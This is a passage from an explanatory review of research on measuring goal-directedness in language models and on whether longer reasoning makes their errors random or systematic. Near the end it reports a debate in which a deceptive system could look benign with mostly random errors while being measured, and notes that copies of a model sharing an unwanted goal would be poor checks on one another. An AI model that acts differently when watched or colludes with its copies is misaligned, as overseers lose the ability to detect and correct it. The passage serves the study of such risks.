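Another version draws sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero in most places. A policy for a sparse reward may have to plan many steps ahead, and this restriction makes it harder to explain arbitrary behaviour with a contrived goal. In experiments with 10,000 small random environments, whether a policy stayed in the same state was the feature that best separated reward-based policies from random ones. Reward-based policies stayed put less often and tended to reach states with more options.

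The researchers also tried the idea on Llama 2, training some copies on every token of mathematics solutions and others on only one or ten random tokens. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by the models' internal activity, even on a different dataset. But training on fewer tokens is only loosely analogous to having a sparse reward, so this result is stronger evidence about detecting a training method than about detecting goals.

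### Trying and succeeding

Both measures give a low score to a system that tries hard and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by comparing a model's performance with what its own capabilities would allow:

score = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

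A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, however limited, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In their simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so measuring repeatedly helps. The researchers also test how well the model can measure by asking it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the main task.

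Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm. Suppose a model's measuring ability would allow an average of 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A less capable model that could average only 16 cm, and does, scores 1 even though its towers are shorter.

The other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building the chosen towers despite random disruptions, and combining all of these steps. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores, but no model clearly used its full abilities on the tower task or the combined one. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured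 each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably take more measurements.

Models ranked similarly on the score across the tasks, which suggests that it measures something stable. This ranking differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers when it only had to build them, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

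The method assumes that a model makes a fuller effort on the small tasks than on the large one. It also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give brief answers may take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity. The study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies, so the results don't cover the systems that now use the most inference compute.

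| Measure | Baseline | Does more inference compute raise it? | Does it separate trying from succeeding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bits | One candidate | Yes, by one bit for each doubling of the candidates | No, it records neither |
| MEG | Random actions | Only if the actions then fit the goal better | No, clumsy pursuit scores low |
| Xu and Rivera's ratio | Randomly drawn policies | Only if the policy changes | Barely, since it allows for small departures from the optimum |
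| Everitt and colleagues' score | Random actions, with the model's own abilities as the upper limit | Only if the model uses more of its abilities | Yes |

The tail-probability measure also requires a preference ordering, but it scores a single outcome, which could be due to luck. The three goal-directedness measures use behaviour across many choices or situations, and none of them requires knowing how many candidates a system considered.

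### Does longer reasoning make errors more random?

If extra inference made a system pursue some unintended goal more effectively, its errors should become more consistent. The most prominent test found the opposite. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's typical answer and the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from the typical one. Their main measure is

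error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. If its errors scatter around the correct answer, it scores 1.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science questions, software tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples each. Questions that led to longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence. These questions were also harder, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was higher in the longer half. Error-incoherence was also higher on software tasks when the agent took more actions.

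This finding concerns cases where a model happens to reason for longer. Deliberately raising the reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. That result is more relevant to a developer deciding how much inference compute to use, and it is weak evidence for the opposite trend. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, so the remaining errors were more systematic.

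*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* explains the comparison within questions differently. A long chain of reasoning may make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones, where incoherence stayed level or rose. Graham and colleagues attribute much of this to the measure. If the most common answer is correct, the bias is almost zero and nearly all the error counts as variance. A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine therefore scores 1.0, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. When each sample is a single letter, the overall score is roughly

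share of answers that differ from the model's most common answer / share of answers that are wrong.

As a model improves, the questions it always gets wrong drop out of the denominator, so the score can rise even if the model's answers vary less. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families.

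Their objection seems less damaging to the result on reasoning length. If long and short reasoning are equally accurate, the denominator is the same for both, so a higher score means the answers varied more. On harder questions the denominator is larger, which by itself would lower the score.

### Evidence of systematic errors

Other studies find that models repeat their errors. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) examines questions where the most common of 20 answers was wrong. The wrong answers were usually concentrated on one option, more so in larger models and those trained for reasoning. Shen and Yao also asked models to answer immediately and then again after reasoning. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same wrong answer 26% to 62% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

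In a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, *MortarBench* (2026) paired each question with two sets of documents. One Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it got the first wrong as when it got the first right. For the other models, the ratio was between 3.0 and 6.8. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance, but differences in difficulty between questions could also produce ratios this high. A model with no false beliefs would have a ratio of nearly 12 if it guessed on a tenth of the questions, with a 50% chance of being wrong, and made random errors on 1% of the rest.

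More reasoning reduces some systematic errors but not others. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested language models for biases known from human psychology and found no model family in which the reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) studied models that write code from images and often ignore a visible exception to a repeated pattern. For one OpenAI model, moderate reasoning effort cut this error rate from 93% to about 40%.

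*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that when agents act over many steps, chance errors in choosing tools accumulate gradually over a run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) found that failed agents contradicted themselves more often when their explanations contained more reasoning words such as "because" and "but". The rate rose from 0.43% in the quarter with the fewest reasoning words to 1.89% in the quarter with the most, but the correlation was only 0.04. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and most consistent of four models.

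These findings are compatible, because a model can tend towards particular wrong answers and still vary more when it reasons for longer. A systematic error also need not serve a goal. A model that misreads the same mortgage rule every time is predictable, like the mouse that always goes left, but not because it is trying to achieve anything. Showing that errors are consistent is therefore only a step towards showing that a system pursues the wrong aim.

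### What each answer would mean for risk

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If most errors are like this, averaging several answers or trying again helps, unless the first attempt has already done something irreversible. Hägele and colleagues also think research should in that case focus relatively more on badly specified rewards. Their tasks had well-defined correct answers, so the results don't show how a model behaves when training rewards the wrong thing. When it does, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve.

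In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that a ratio offers little reassurance, because a very capable system might make hardly any errors, nearly all of them random, and score close to 1 while still pursuing a goal effectively. The paper's authors replied in the comments that such a system's unintended goals would at least vary from one occasion to another, and that a deceptive system would show up as bias because it consistently achieves an outcome its developers don't want. RobertM suggested to another commenter that a deceptive system could look friendly, with mostly random errors, while people were measuring it. The authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured and revised the blog post. Another commenter noted that varied behaviour can be optimal. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random,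 and its choices would count as noise under a measure based on variance.

If a model's errors are systematic, drawing more samples from it can make the final answer less accurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, each gets 20%, and a majority vote over many samples will pick the correct answer. If 80% of the wrong answers agree, that answer gets 48% and wins, and more samples make this more certain. Shen and Yao therefore consult different models when a model's answer changes during its reasoning, and these models solve the question without seeing either of its answers. This method beat ordinary reasoning in 12 of 14 comparisons and needed the other models on about 17% of questions. The same problem arises with unwanted goals. A thousand copies of a model that shared one would all push toward it, so they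 would be poor checks on one another.

Selection can also turn random errors into systematic ones. In the earlier example where one answer in 1,000 was worthless but got the top score, best-of-10,000 displayed a worthless answer almost every time. This consistency came from a flaw in the scorer, but an observer who saw only the displayed answers might think the system was trying to produce worthless ones. Neither the selection bits nor the divergence would show which explanation was correct.
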